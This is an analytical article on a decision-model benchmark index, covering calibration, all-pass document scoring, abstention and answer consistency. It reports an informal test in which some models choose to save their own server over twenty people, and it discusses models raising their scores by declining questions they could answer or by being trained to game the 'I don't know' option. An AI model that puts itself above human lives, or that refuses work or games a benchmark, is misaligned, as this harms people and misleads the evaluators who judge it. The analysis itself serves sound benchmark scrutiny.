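| Decision Score | 90.5 | 89.7 |
| Checks avoided per 1,000 questions | 0 | 780 |
| Money saved per 1,000 questions | $0 | $39,000 |

Model A has higher accuracy and a higher Decision Score, but it is useless to this company because none of its answers reach the threshold.

Overconfidence can also do a lot of harm at one threshold while barely changing the score. If the overconfident ticket router from the earlier example gave all 700 of its tickets a confidence of exactly 0.96 and got 85% right, the mismatch would lower its score by 50 × 0.11² = 0.6 points. For a company with a threshold of 0.9, where an error costs $10 and a check costs $1, the 105 misrouted tickets would cost $1,050, while checking all 700 tickets without the model would cost $700. The score falls so little because the overconfidence hurts only users with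 thresholds between 0.85 and 0.96.

Log loss gives more weight to extreme thresholds. It weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), according to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, so 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as 0.5. But log loss would also give an infinite penalty for a single wrong answer with full confidence, and it would break the incentive to choose the most likely answer. The paper instead proposes averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds. A hospital and a newsletter would choose different ranges, so a public index that did this would have to publish several rankings.

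A company with its own labelled examples can calculate its average payoff directly. At its threshold t, this is the share of answers with confidence above t, multiplied by (the accuracy of those answers − t). For Model B above, that is 0.78 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.039 of the cost of an error, or $39 per question.

Labelled examples can also be used to correct poor calibration, but the Decision Score treats calibration as a fixed property of the model. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) splits the Brier score into calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss comes from setting the threshold as if the model's probabilities were accurate. Refinement loss remains even with the best threshold for each user, because the model cannot fully separate the two classes.

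In *Beyond Ranking*, Lin (2026) found that much of Jev's error could be corrected. Lin had Jev estimate the probability that passages were relevant to search queries, and compared these estimates with human assessors' labels. Only 66% of the pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. A two-parameter correction, fitted on 2,257 pairs from an earlier collection, removed much of the overconfidence. Jev's Brier score was then lower than those of FLAN-UL2 (an older language model) and three specialised ranking models, mainly because Jev was better at separating relevant passages from irrelevant ones. A company that can make such a correction should therefore not rule out a model just because overconfidence lowers its Decision Score.

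### Where does a language model's probability come from?

A decision model always returns the p used in the formula, but a language model's parsed answer doesn't include one. Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 2 doesn't specify what value of p was used for the language models in its ranking.

If the tester reads no probability and sets p to 1, a right answer scores 100 and a wrong one 0, so the Decision Score is 100 times the accuracy. The effect of setting p to 1 depends on how often the model is right. The table compares this score with the one the same model would get if it gave every answer a confidence equal to its accuracy.

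| Accuracy | Score with p = 1 | Score with p = accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 92 | 92.3 |
| 86% | 86 | 87.0 |
| 50% | 50 | 62.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 52.0 |

The first two rows match the shares of AA-Paperclip documents that Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna pass, so the choice would make little difference on that test. On a test as hard as HLE-MultiChoice, it could change the score by tens of points, unless the model declined most of the questions it could not answer.

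A tester could also ask the language model to write down a confidence figure, or read the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. Neither worked well on the Qwen model that Damani and colleagues trained for correctness alone. Its written confidence gave a Brier score of 0.37, which equals its error rate and is the score it would get by setting p to 1 on every question. Token probabilities gave 0.36. The model had usually reached an answer during its reasoning, so it gave the tokens in the final answer probabilities close to 1. Larger and newer models may do better, especially if their developers trained them to report confidence.

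The two best language models in the launch results scored about 3 points higher than Drex Max v1.1. If Artificial Analysis set p to 1 for them, that gap probably understates their lead, because even rough but sensible confidence estimates would have raised their scores on questions that were hard for them.

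## Can a model get every question about a document right?

AA-Paperclip is the most heavily weighted test in the index. Artificial Analysis built it from 1,500 private documents, including résumés, receipts, invoices, and research papers on AI and machine learning. For each document, a model makes five decisions and extracts ten facts, and it passes only if all 15 answers are right. When version 2 came out, the best decision model passed 63% of the documents and the best language model passed 92%.

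Extraction questions ask a model to find information in a document. Liquid AI demonstrates its own decision models with an invoice that isn't part of AA-Paperclip but illustrates such questions. ACME SA asks for "1 234,50 EUR" by 03/04/2026, with a note that the day comes first. The model has to find the issuer, the amount due, the payment deadline and the amount of VAT. It could misread the total as 123,450 euros or the date as 4 March. The invoice doesn't mention VAT, so the right answer to the last question is "not found".

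A decision takes a further step. To judge whether the same invoice is overdue on 10 April, a model must find the due date, read it correctly and then compare it with 10 April.

Decision models choose from options, so an extraction question presumably comes with a list of candidate values, unless the model has a special mode for reading values. Liquid AI added such a mode to its models on 16 November. Picking the right total from a list is easier than finding it without one.

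### How 97% of answers becomes 63% of documents

Drex Max v1.1 gets 97% of single answers right and Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max) gets 99%, but the two models are 29 points apart on whole documents.

If a model gets each answer right with probability a, and its errors are independent, it gets all 15 right with probability a¹⁵. For Drex Max, 0.97¹⁵ is 0.63, which matches its published pass rate. The last column of this table shows the single-answer accuracy that would produce each model's pass rate if its errors were independent.

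| Model | Documents passed | Implied accuracy on single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max) | 92% | 99.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna (Max) | 86% | 99.0% |
| Drex Max v1.1 | 63% | 97.0% |
| GLiDE v1.2 | 62% | 96.9% |
| Decider v1.2 | 55% | 96.1% |
| Clef | 36% | 93.4% |
| Celeris-1.1 Decision | 24% | 90.9% |

The models' pass rates span 68 points, while their implied accuracies span less than 9. All-pass scoring spreads the models out because it depends on how many errors they make, and a model with 97% accuracy makes three times as many errors as one with 99%. Of the 22,500 answers, Drex Max gets about 675 wrong and Haiku about 225.

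The wider spread makes differences easier to see, but no more certain. With 1,500 documents, chance alone can move a pass rate near 63% by about 2.4 points in either direction, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that Drex Max is better than GLiDE. If single answers were scored instead, chance would move the accuracy by only about 0.2 points, but the lead would also shrink to 0.1 points.

### Rounding and clustered errors

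The simple calculation works less well for Haiku, since 0.99¹⁵ is 0.86 and Haiku passes 92%. Rounding could explain the whole difference, because a published 99% can mean anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, which corresponds to pass rates from 80% to 93%. For Drex Max, the same rounding allows pass rates from 59% to 68%, so its exact match with the calculation is partly luck.

Another possible explanation is that Haiku's errors tend to occur together. A blurred receipt can cause five errors, but the model still fails only one document. At 97% accuracy, a model makes 450 errors on 1,000 documents. If each error were in a different document, 450 documents would fail and the pass rate would be 55%. If each failed document had 15 errors, only 30 documents would fail and the pass rate would be 97%.

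Dividing the number of errors by the number of failed documents gives a rough measure of clustering. Drex Max makes about 1.2 errors per failed document, which is what independent errors would produce. Haiku makes 1.9 if its accuracy is exactly 99%, which would be clear clustering, but only about 1 if its accuracy is 99.4%. The figures are rounded too coarsely to tell whether Haiku's errors cluster.

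### Decisions cause most of the failures

Drex Max gets all ten extractions right on 88% of the documents, but all five decisions right on only 71%, even though there are half as many decisions. Artificial Analysis reports that when decision models fail to get a whole document right, it is usually because of a wrong decision.

Drex Max gets at least one decision wrong on 29% of the documents, at least one extraction wrong on 12%, and at least one of either wrong on 37%. So about 4% of the documents have both kinds of error, 25% have only decision errors and 8% have only extraction errors. If errors are independent, the model gets about 93.4% of single decisions and 98.7% of single extractions right, which average to the expected 97% over the 15 questions. By this estimate, a decision is about five times as likely to be wrong as an extraction.

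This may be partly because decisions need intermediate steps. A language model can write out the steps before it answers, but other decision models may share Jev's weakness at comparing dates and doing arithmetic.

This division of errors affects how much work it takes for people to check the results. A reviewer can verify an extracted total by looking at the invoice, and Liquid AI's models make this easier by returning the characters they read the value from. But to verify a decision, the reviewer may have to read the document and make the judgement again.

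Decision models have improved since the launch. Artificial Analysis reported on 7 December that Subquadratic's Snap 1.3 passes 69% of the documents, up from 62% for Snap 1.2. Its score on AA-Paperclip rose by 6 points. The higher pass rate accounts for 3.5 of those points, and a lower Brier score for the rest. Snap 1.3 still fails almost four times as many documents as Haiku did at launch.

### One confidence figure for 15 answers

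The Decision Score requires a single probability for each document, the joint confidence, which Artificial Analysis calculates by multiplying the probabilities of the model's 15 answers. If every answer has a probability of 0.97, the joint confidence is 0.63. If 14 answers have a probability of 1 and the last has 0.5, the joint confidence is 0.5, so even one doubtful answer makes it low.

Slight overconfidence in each answer can become large overconfidence about a whole document, because the probabilities are multiplied together. Suppose a model answers 15 questions per document and gives each answer a 0.99 probability of being right, but only 97% are right and the errors are independent. Multiplying its probabilities gives a 0.86 chance of getting every question about a document right, but it does so for only 63% of documents. The model is overconfident by 2 percentage points per answer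 and 23 points per document.

Something like this may explain Clef's poor Brier score of 0.27. If Clef had the same joint confidence for every document, a value of 0.56 would produce that score. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.962 per answer, less than 3 points above the implied accuracy of 93.4%. Underconfidence of about 5 points per answer would produce the same score. Either way, a model's probabilities can be fairly good for single answers but poor for the whole document.

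The product can be misleading even when every probability is accurate, because it treats the 15 answers as independent. Suppose an invoice's due date is written as 03/04/2026, which could mean 3 April or 4 March. A model gives 3 April a probability of 0.8, so it gives the same probability to each of three answers that depend on the date: when the payment is due, whether it was overdue on 20 March, and which quarter the due date falls in. The product of the three probabilities is 0.51, but the answers are either all right or all wrong, so the true chance of getting all three right is 0.8. If the other 12 answers are certain, the document's expected Decision Score is 78, instead of the 82 it would be with an accurate joint confidence.

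The product of the probabilities goes wrong when several answers depend on the same uncertain reading, as with the date. Errors can cluster in difficult documents without causing this problem. If a receipt is blurred and the model lowers all its probabilities to match, the product may be about right.

The product can also be too low by much more than it can be too high. When all 15 answers have an accurate probability of 0.97, the true chance that all are right ranges from 0.55, if no two errors coincide, to 0.97, if they always do. The product of 0.63 is therefore at most 0.08 too high, but it can be 0.34 too low. A company that set its threshold by this joint confidence would tend to send documents for human review that the model had handled correctly.

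### Should one wrong answer fail the whole document?

All-pass scoring makes most sense when software acts on a document without anyone reading it. If a model gets the payee wrong, the money goes to the wrong company, even if its other 14 answers are right. LlamaIndex's *Introducing ExtractBench*, which presents another test of document extraction, argues that extraction has to meet a higher standard when no person checks for mistakes. The company micro1 similarly argues that a few misread or missing rows in a long business document can corrupt a whole analysis without anyone noticing. Both companies are promoting their own benchmarks, but the argument is sound for this kind of work.

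Many users need only a few of the answers, though. A company that pays invoices might want the payee, the total and the due date. If Drex Max has an estimated accuracy of 98.7% per extraction and its errors are independent, it would get all three right on about 96% of documents. If the company also needed one decision, such as which department should pay, the figure would be about 90%. These estimates are rough because some facts are harder to extract than others, but both are well above the 63% in the ranking. For a form with 40 values to extract and no decisions, the figure would fall to about 60%.

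The pass rate therefore depends on Artificial Analysis's choice of 15 questions per document as well as on the model. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly, with independent errors, would pass 74% of documents with ten questions each and 40% of documents with 30. The choice affects all models, so it need not change their order, but the 63% is not an estimate of how much paperwork Drex Max can handle in a real office.

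All-pass scoring also fails a model on a document whether it gets one answer slightly wrong or all 15 badly wrong. Mantle's *Assets & Wealth Extraction Benchmark*, which uses documents from the investment business, scores each field separately. It sorts errors into types such as missing values, wrong signs, dates up to three days off, and numbers wrong by a power of ten because the model missed that a table was in thousands. Developers can use this to find out what to fix. But estimating how many documents will need no correction still requires an all-pass rate, because field accuracy alone can leave that share anywhere from 55% to 97%.

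Publishing both figures for every model would serve more users than publishing either one alone. A company could use the single-answer accuracy to estimate how well a model would do on the few fields it needs. It might also be able to have a person check only the uncertain answers instead of whole documents. If the payee has a probability of 0.99 and the due date 0.6, software can accept the payee and have a person look up the date.

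All-pass scoring also magnifies the effect of faults in the reference answers. LandingAI, which sells document-reading software, examined its product's mistakes on about 5,300 questions about document images. It counted 45 real errors and attributed another 18 to faults in the dataset. LandingAI has an interest in blaming the dataset, but if its count is right, nearly 30% of the apparent errors were not the software's fault. That is only about one faulty question in 300, but at the same rate about 5% of AA-Paperclip's documents would contain at least one, which could account for more than half of Haiku's failures. The faults would explain a much smaller share of the failures of decision models, which fail at least 31% of documents.

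Other benchmarks handle this risk differently. LlamaIndex has published ExtractBench's documents and scoring code, so outsiders can look for faulty answers, but developers can also train on the documents. ExtractBench covers 370 business documents of 67 types, a much wider variety than AA-Paperclip's. Mantle generates its PDFs from known answers, which gives it an exact answer key and keeps the documents out of older training data. But generated documents may lack the stains, bad scans and odd layouts that make real receipts hard to read.

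## Does a model know when it does not know?

A decision model can choose only from the options it receives, so it can decline a question only if declining is one of them. For two of the six tests in the index, Artificial Analysis reports how often a model declines instead of giving a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience-Decision consists of factual questions, and HLE-MultiChoice consists of expert-level academic questions. On both, the model can use only what it learned in training, which is often not enough to answer correctly.

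### Where the questions come from

AA-Omniscience-Decision is a multiple-choice version of AA-Omniscience, a test for language models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the original test in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health, business and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis, a language-model agent generated the questions from authoritative sources. In the original test, the model writes a short answer without tools, and another language model grades it as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

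When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, it argued that most benchmarks encourage hallucination because they reward right answers without penalizing wrong ones, so a model loses nothing by guessing. AA-Omniscience adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining. Overall scores range from −100 to 100. On difficult questions, all but three of the models tested at launch were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

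In October 2026 Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions. According to its methodology for language models, it dropped the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, and added some new ones. The decision version may not contain the same 3,000 questions. Both versions are numbered 1.1, but the only change the company announced to the decision version was to the wording of "I don't know". The index's overview doesn't give the number of questions or options.

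Listing the options makes a factual question easier. Suppose a test asks which element Marguerite Perey discovered in 1939. Without options, a model has to produce the answer itself. If the options are astatine, francium, promethium and technetium, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and a model that knows only that Perey was French might pick francium because of its name. The difficulty therefore depends on how well Artificial Analysis chose the incorrect options, which outsiders can't see.

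HLE-MultiChoice comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a public test that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created after leading models passed 90% on popular older tests. Experts submitted the questions, and the organisers rejected those that leading models could already answer. Scale AI says that 24% of the 2,500 questions are multiple choice and 14% require an image. Artificial Analysis uses only the multiple-choice questions without images. If images are as common in multiple-choice questions as in the others, that leaves about 520 questions. Each has at least five possible answers besides the option to decline.

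The exam's creators have since cleaned up the questions into a 1,000-question version, HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis adopted for its Intelligence Index. The Decision Index still uses the original exam, so it may include faulty questions that the creators later fixed or removed. Such faults favour cautious models. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the true answer with a confidence of 0.9 scores 9.5 instead of 99.5, while a model that declines loses almost nothing.

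### Ten wordings of "I don't know"

Both tests now rotate among ten wordings of the option to decline. Artificial Analysis says version 2 as a whole should guard against gaming, but it doesn't give a specific reason for this change. The likely reason is that a developer could train a model to raise or lower the probability of a fixed phrase such as "I don't know", which would change the model's score without making it any better at recognising what it doesn't know.

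The same problem can arise without gaming. A model might often choose "I don't know" but rarely choose "I am not certain enough to answer", just because its training text used the two phrases differently. With a single wording, part of its score would depend on which phrase Artificial Analysis picked. Using ten wordings averages out some of this effect.

They don't stop a developer from training a model to follow a broader rule, such as declining whenever a question looks like a graduate exam. A model that can interpret all ten phrases can apply that rule to any of them. This would raise its score on HLE-MultiChoice if it usually gets such questions wrong, and might also make it safer to use.

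### How much does declining earn?

In the Decision Score, p is the confidence in the chosen answer and c records whether that answer is right. The index's overview explains how declined questions are treated: "Probability on 'I don't know' lowers p." If a model gives that option a probability of 0.95, at most 0.05 is left for any real answer. With p = 0.05 and c = 0, the formula gives 50 × (1 − 0.0025), or 49.9, so a model that firmly declines to answer scores about 50.

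This reading assumes that "I don't know" never counts as the chosen answer in the formula. If it did, and counted as wrong, a model that declined with a probability of 0.95 would score only 4.9. A model would then gain little by declining more often, but Artificial Analysis attributes Snap 1.3's gain on HLE-MultiChoice to doing so.

The score is less clear when a model only leans towards declining. Suppose it gives "I don't know" 0.4, francium 0.3, and the other three elements 0.1 each. Declining is its most probable option, so the question doesn't count towards its accuracy. The model scores 75.5 if the formula treats francium as the chosen answer and counts it as right, but 45.5 if the formula counts every declined question as not right. The overview's wording allows either reading. The difference almost disappears when a model puts nearly all of its probability on declining.

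The next table compares a firm refusal with two ways of guessing, for a model whose best guess has a chance q of being right. On average, a guess made with full confidence scores 100 × q, and one made with accurate confidence scores 50 × (1 + q²).

| Chance that the guess is right | Declines | Guesses with full confidence | Guesses with accurate confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 5 | 50.1 |
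| 10% | 50 | 10 | 50.5 |
| 25% | 50 | 25 | 53.1 |
| 70% | 50 | 70 | 74.5 |

A perfectly calibrated model never gains by declining to answer, because the software already passes a question on when the model's confidence is low. But it gains almost nothing by answering very hard questions. An overconfident model can gain tens of points by declining.

Guessing can raise a model's expected score even when its reported confidence is inaccurate. If a model reports confidence p and its chance of being right is q, its expected score is 50 × (1 + 2pq − p²). This is above 50, the score for declining, whenever p is less than twice q. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score from answering than from declining if it reports a confidence below 0.2, and a lower one if it reports more.

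For a model that either answers with full confidence or declines, the Decision Score is a rescaled version of AA-Omniscience's measure. A right answer scores 100, a wrong one 0 and a declined one 50, instead of 1, −1 and 0. On both scales, guessing has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The Decision Score also gives credit for levels of confidence between full confidence and declining.

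### The non-hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis also reports accuracy and the non-hallucination rate for each of these tests. Accuracy is the share of all questions on which the model's most probable option is correct, so declined questions count against it. The non-hallucination rate is 1 minus the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines for AA-Omniscience as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of incorrect, partial and unattempted ones. Multiple-choice tests have no partial answers, so if the definition otherwise carries over, the non-hallucination rate is the share of questions the model declined among those it didn't get right.

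The non-hallucination rate doesn't count right answers, so it can be misleading on its own. Suppose one model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Another gets 90 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5, so its rate is only 50%, although it makes half as many mistakes. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 100% and an accuracy of zero.

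The same caution applies to the low hallucination rates of some language models. Artificial Analysis gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon on the current AA-Omniscience, the lowest of any model, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Argon states a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, which doesn't mean that 4% of all its answers are false.

### Snap 1.3 declines more, but not more wisely

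Subquadratic's Snap 1.3 raised its score on HLE-MultiChoice while attempting fewer questions and getting fewer right. The first two rows of this table are published figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | Snap 1.2 | Snap 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 50% | 22% |
| Right, of all questions | 9% | 2% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 41% | 20% |
| Right, of attempted questions | 18% | 9% |
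| Non-hallucination rate | 55% | 80% |

Snap 1.3 gives half as many wrong answers as the previous version, and its non-hallucination rate is much better. But its accuracy on the questions it attempts has also halved. If the new version had learned to recognise which questions it could answer, that accuracy should have risen, because it would have declined mainly the questions it was likely to get wrong.

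Snap 1.3 seems to have dropped a larger share of Snap 1.2's right answers than of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 questions, it attempts 28 fewer than Snap 1.2 and gets 7 fewer right. If it simply stopped attempting some of the questions that Snap 1.2 attempted, 25% of the answers it dropped were right, compared with 9% of those it kept. Rounding can't explain this, because the unrounded accuracy on attempted questions would still be at least 16% for Snap 1.2 and at most 12% for Snap 1.3. Luck may have played some part, because if the test has about 520 questions, Snap 1.3's score of 2% is only about ten right answers.

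Neither version shows much ability on these questions. Blind guessing gets 20% right with five possible answers and 10% with ten. Snap 1.3 may even do worse than chance on the questions it attempts. This can happen because the organisers kept questions that other models had answered incorrectly, so the most plausible answer is often wrong.

The score can rise even as the answers get worse if the model declines more questions. Suppose both versions gave every attempted answer a confidence of 0.8, an invented figure, and scored 50 on every declined question. Snap 1.2 would then average 32.4 on the questions it attempted and 41.2 on the whole test. Snap 1.3 would average 25.3 on its attempts but 44.6 on the whole test, because it attempts far fewer questions.

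If Snap's confidence were constant and the same in both versions, its score would rise only if that confidence were above 0.5. Below that, the 7 points of lost accuracy would lower the score more than the avoided errors would raise it. Since the score did rise, either Snap often gave wrong answers with fairly high confidence, or its confidence also changed between the versions.

In this example, both versions would have done better to decline every question and score 50. If Snap 1.3 were equally confident in every answer it attempted, its attempts would raise its score only if that confidence were below about 0.18, twice its accuracy on them. Its confidence could hardly be that low, because the most probable of six options (five answers and declining) has a probability of at least 0.17. Snap 1.3 could still score above 50 if it were much more confident in its few right answers than in its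 wrong ones, but the published figures don't show whether it is.

The effect on the whole index was modest. Artificial Analysis lists Snap 1.3's largest gains as 11 points on AA-Symmetry and 6 on AA-Paperclip, so the model presumably gained no more than 6 points on HLE-MultiChoice. That test has a weight of 15%, so it contributed at most 0.9 points to the model's 4-point rise on the index.

### Is restraint what the test should reward?

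There is a good case for rewarding Snap 1.3 for declining hard questions, such as those from expert exams, because software can pass them to a language model. Subquadratic sells Snap for this use, to handle the routine steps in an agent's work and leave the hard ones to a language model.

In the earlier ticket example, an error costs $10 and a check costs $1. At those costs, if software acts on every answer Snap attempts, Snap 1.2 saves $50 in checks over 100 questions like these but causes $410 in errors, for a net loss of $360. Snap 1.3 saves $22 and causes $200 in errors, for a net loss of $178. The newer version is better for this user, but sending all 100 questions to a person would be better still.

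The case for declining to answer is stronger where errors can harm people. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) criticises medical question-answering benchmarks for measuring accuracy but not whether the model should have withheld an answer. It calls prudent abstention necessary for safe use in medicine, where information is often incomplete or ambiguous. A benchmark that gave no credit for declining would encourage developers to build models that answer when they should abstain.

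Artificial Analysis lists HLE-MultiChoice as its test of reasoning, but for models as weak at it as Snap, the score mostly measures whether they decline to answer instead of guessing confidently. A model that guesses with full confidence and gets 20% of the questions right scores 20. If its developer trains it to decline every question, it scores 50, which adds 4.5 points to its index score. To gain another 4.5 points through reasoning, the model would have to solve 60% of the questions with full confidence and decline the rest.

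Small improvements in reasoning change the index little by comparison. If a model that declined every question starts guessing, with a 20% success rate and accurate confidence, it gains 2 points on the test and 0.3 on the index. A model that can't solve any of the questions can also score higher than one that solves 30% of them but is certain of every answer. The second model may be more useful to a company that can correct the model's confidence with labelled examples.

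This is partly because the questions are so hard. The same scoring rule would reward ability on a test where decision models could get most answers right, since declining would then lose up to half of the available points. Hard questions also make excessive caution difficult to detect. Artificial Analysis removes questions from AA-Omniscience once they become too easy, and Humanity's Last Exam excluded easy questions from the start. A model that declined too readily would lose few points on either test, but it could fail its users badly by declining simple work. A test that mixed easy questions with impossible ones would show whether a model can tell them apart.

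Declining often can also help a model on AA-Symmetry, because a model that always declines is consistent. The separate accuracy figure for HLE-MultiChoice is a better guide than the Decision Score to how well a decision model reasons, especially when read alongside the share of questions the model attempted.

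## Do the answers hold when a question is reworded?

AA-Symmetry tests whether a model gives the same answer when the form of a question changes. Artificial Analysis creates 440 variations of 120 questions, for example by reordering the options, swapping their labels or negating yes/no questions. It then compares the model's choice and confidence across the forms of each question.

The urgency question from the support-ticket example could take these three forms. The probabilities are invented.

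| Form | Question | Options, in order | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Is the message urgent? | Yes, No | Yes, 0.97 |
| Reordered | Is the message urgent? | No, Yes | Yes, 0.94 |
| Negated | Is it false that the message is urgent? | Yes, No | No, 0.90 |

All three answers mean that the message is urgent, so the model's choice stays the same, though its confidence changes. If the model had answered "Yes" to the negated question, it would have contradicted itself. Whether the customer got a quick reply would then depend on how a developer phrased the question.

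### Favourite letters and positions

Researchers documented this problem in language models years before Jev. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) traced it mainly to a preference for certain option labels, such as the letter A, regardless of what the letter stood for. Models also favoured certain positions in the list, but less regularly. *Look at the Text* (2024) argued that reading a language model's choice from the text it writes is more robust than reading it from the probability of its first token. Decision models, some of which get their probabilities from the option letters, cannot use that safeguard.

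Later language models had the same problem. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) took multiple-choice questions about teaching, moved the correct answers through all four positions, and found that some models avoided option D. Yao, Cen and colleagues, in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, report that minor changes in phrasing can significantly affect performance and propose training models on varied wordings.

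Decision models differ widely in how often their answers change when the options are reordered. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) put more than 58,000 questions about social stereotypes to twelve models, including decision models and ordinary language models. They asked each question twice, swapping the first two of its three options the second time. The swap changed between 0% and 72.6% of the answers, depending on the model and the type of question. The decision model Von never changed its choice, Clef changed it on 5% to 10% of questions, and Laya on 22% to 33%.

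One of the questions describes a neighbourhood with a rich part and a poor part, and asks who uses drugs. The description doesn't include that information, so the right answer is "Can't answer". Laya gave "poor people" a probability of 0.83 when that option was listed first, and "rich people" 0.84 when that option was first instead.

The order of the options matters most when several are plausible. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, as a decision model on questions with 20 options. When the model judged each option alone, its top three options received 99.9% of the probability on 83% of the questions in one dataset and 93% in another. Changing the order mostly affected which of these few options the model chose.

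A developer can reduce the effect by asking the question several times. *IJev* (2026) describes a method that rotates the list so that every option appears once in every position, and then averages the probabilities. With four options, this takes four readings. The average can still depend on the original order, because the rotations cover only four of the 24 possible arrangements. The developer can remove this dependence by first sorting the options by something unrelated to their original order, such as the score each one gets when the model reads it alone.

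### Labels and negations

Many decision models let a developer give each option a label, such as Billing, and a definition, such as "invoices, payments and refunds". The developer expects the model to follow the definition. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, tested whether Von and three versions of Laya do. On ordinary classification tasks, one version of Laya was right 85% of the time with labels and definitions and 86% with labels alone. When the researchers gave each option another option's label but kept the definitions correct, that version's accuracy fell to 14%, while Von's stayed at 85%.

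The cause was a small difference in the software. Laya's code writes both the label and the definition into the model's input, while Von's writes only the definition. Without altering either model's weights, the researchers removed the labels from Laya's input and added them to Von's. Changing the labels then no longer had any effect on Laya, and Von's accuracy under the wrong labels fell to 23%.

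This kind of consistency can reduce accuracy. Without labels in its input, the same version of Laya dropped from 85% to 81% accuracy on the ordinary tasks, because a good label is useful evidence. But its accuracy rose from 74% to 89% on a test of routing rules that appeared only in the definitions. A model that ignores labels therefore suits a company with carefully written rules better than a company that supplies only short names.

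Negation was a separate problem, and it affected Von too. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions, the four models failed to reverse their answers on about 97% to 98% of them, so they contradicted themselves. Explicitly instructing the version of Laya described above to pay attention to the negation made almost no difference.

The researchers did not test Jev, but it has a related problem. Rafe and Das, whom Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite, found that swapping yes and no changed about half of Jev's answers.

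Confidence thresholds catch only some of these failures. In the test of option order, models usually had lower confidence on questions where their answer changed, so software with a threshold would pass more of those questions to a person. With wrong labels, Laya's right answers had higher confidence than its wrong ones in only 24% of comparisons between the two, down from 81% with normal labels. Software with a threshold would then tend to act on the wrong answers and send the right ones for checking.

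Azizi and colleagues suggest a simple check that works even on hosted models. A developer asks the same question twice, changing only the labels, and compares the probabilities. On the routing test, Laya made different choices in the two calls on 19% of the questions. Excluding those questions raised its accuracy from 74% to 89%.

### The Symmetry Score

For AA-Symmetry, Artificial Analysis scores a question 0 if the model's most probable option changes between its forms. Otherwise it takes the probability p of that option in each form and measures how far it is above chance:

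(p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

where K is the number of options. This gives 0 for a blind guess and 1 for certainty. The question's score is 1 minus the range of these values, meaning the highest minus the lowest. The results go on a scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose a question has four options and the model always chooses the same one, with a probability that varies between 0.7 and 0.9. The lowest value is (0.7 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60 and the highest is (0.9 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.87. The range is 0.27, so the question scores 73 out of 100.

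The same drift lowers the score more when there are fewer options. A shift of 0.2 in probability lowers it by 27 points with four options and by 40 with two. In the urgency example, the probability moves by 0.07, so the question scores 86.

A small shift in probability can also lower the score more than a large one. If the probability of "Yes" moves from 0.51 to 0.49, the top option changes and the question scores 0. If it moves from 0.95 to 0.55, the top option stays the same, and the question scores 20. This makes sense for software that acts on every top answer. But software with a threshold of 0.9 would pass the first question to a person under both wordings, while it would act on the second under one wording and pass it to a person under the other.

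The score also does not depend on whether the answer is right. A model that sent every ticket to Billing with a probability of 0.99 would score 100 on routing questions.

Models can answer consistently and still give opposite answers. In *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem*, an informal test, Landes (2026) asked 14 models whether to divert a runaway trolley from twenty people onto the model's own server. The test used 24 wordings, each with the consequences in two orders. GPT-6 Luna saved the people in all 48 versions, Von saved the server in 47, and Jev saved the server in 16.

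If these were 48 forms of one AA-Symmetry question, Von would score 0 for changing its answer once, and Jev would also score 0. GPT-6 Luna would lose points only for changes in its confidence. The score depends on a model's worst pair of forms, so adding forms can lower it but not raise it.

### Why do models that decline look so consistent?

Mammoth 27B (96) and Elephant 9B (93), both from Baseten, had the two highest scores on AA-Symmetry at launch. For four models, Artificial Analysis also published the share of questions on which the model chose the same answer in every form. The last column converts these shares into numbers of questions, assuming that all 120 count equally.

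| Model | Same answer in every form | Questions on which the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mammoth 27B | 99% | 1 |
| Drex Max v1.1 | 91% | 11 |
| GLiDE v1.2 | 88% | about 14 |
| Clef | 67% | 40 |

A changed answer scores 0, so a model's Symmetry Score can't be higher than the percentage in the middle column, apart from rounding. Clef therefore scored at most about 67. Drex Max and GLiDE differ by only three or four questions, which is too few to show that one is more consistent.

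Clef changes its answer much more often on AA-Symmetry than in the test by Mozo Quesada and colleagues. AA-Symmetry gives it more chances to change, since each question has several forms. If each new form had a 10% chance of changing the answer, independently of the others, at least one of three new forms would change it on 27% of questions. The negated questions may explain some of the remaining difference.

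Artificial Analysis attributes the Baseten models' lead to a high rate of abstention. These models often choose "I don't know" with high confidence in every form of a question. A model that gave that option a probability of 0.99 on every question would score 100, because rewording would change neither its top option nor its confidence.

Declining also avoids the hardest part of the test, because a model that declines can give the same reply when the question is negated. A model that classifies a message as urgent has to switch from "Yes" to "No".

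A firm refusal to answer earns about half credit on the two knowledge tests and full credit on AA-Symmetry, so a model that always declined would get all 15 points that AA-Symmetry can add to the index.

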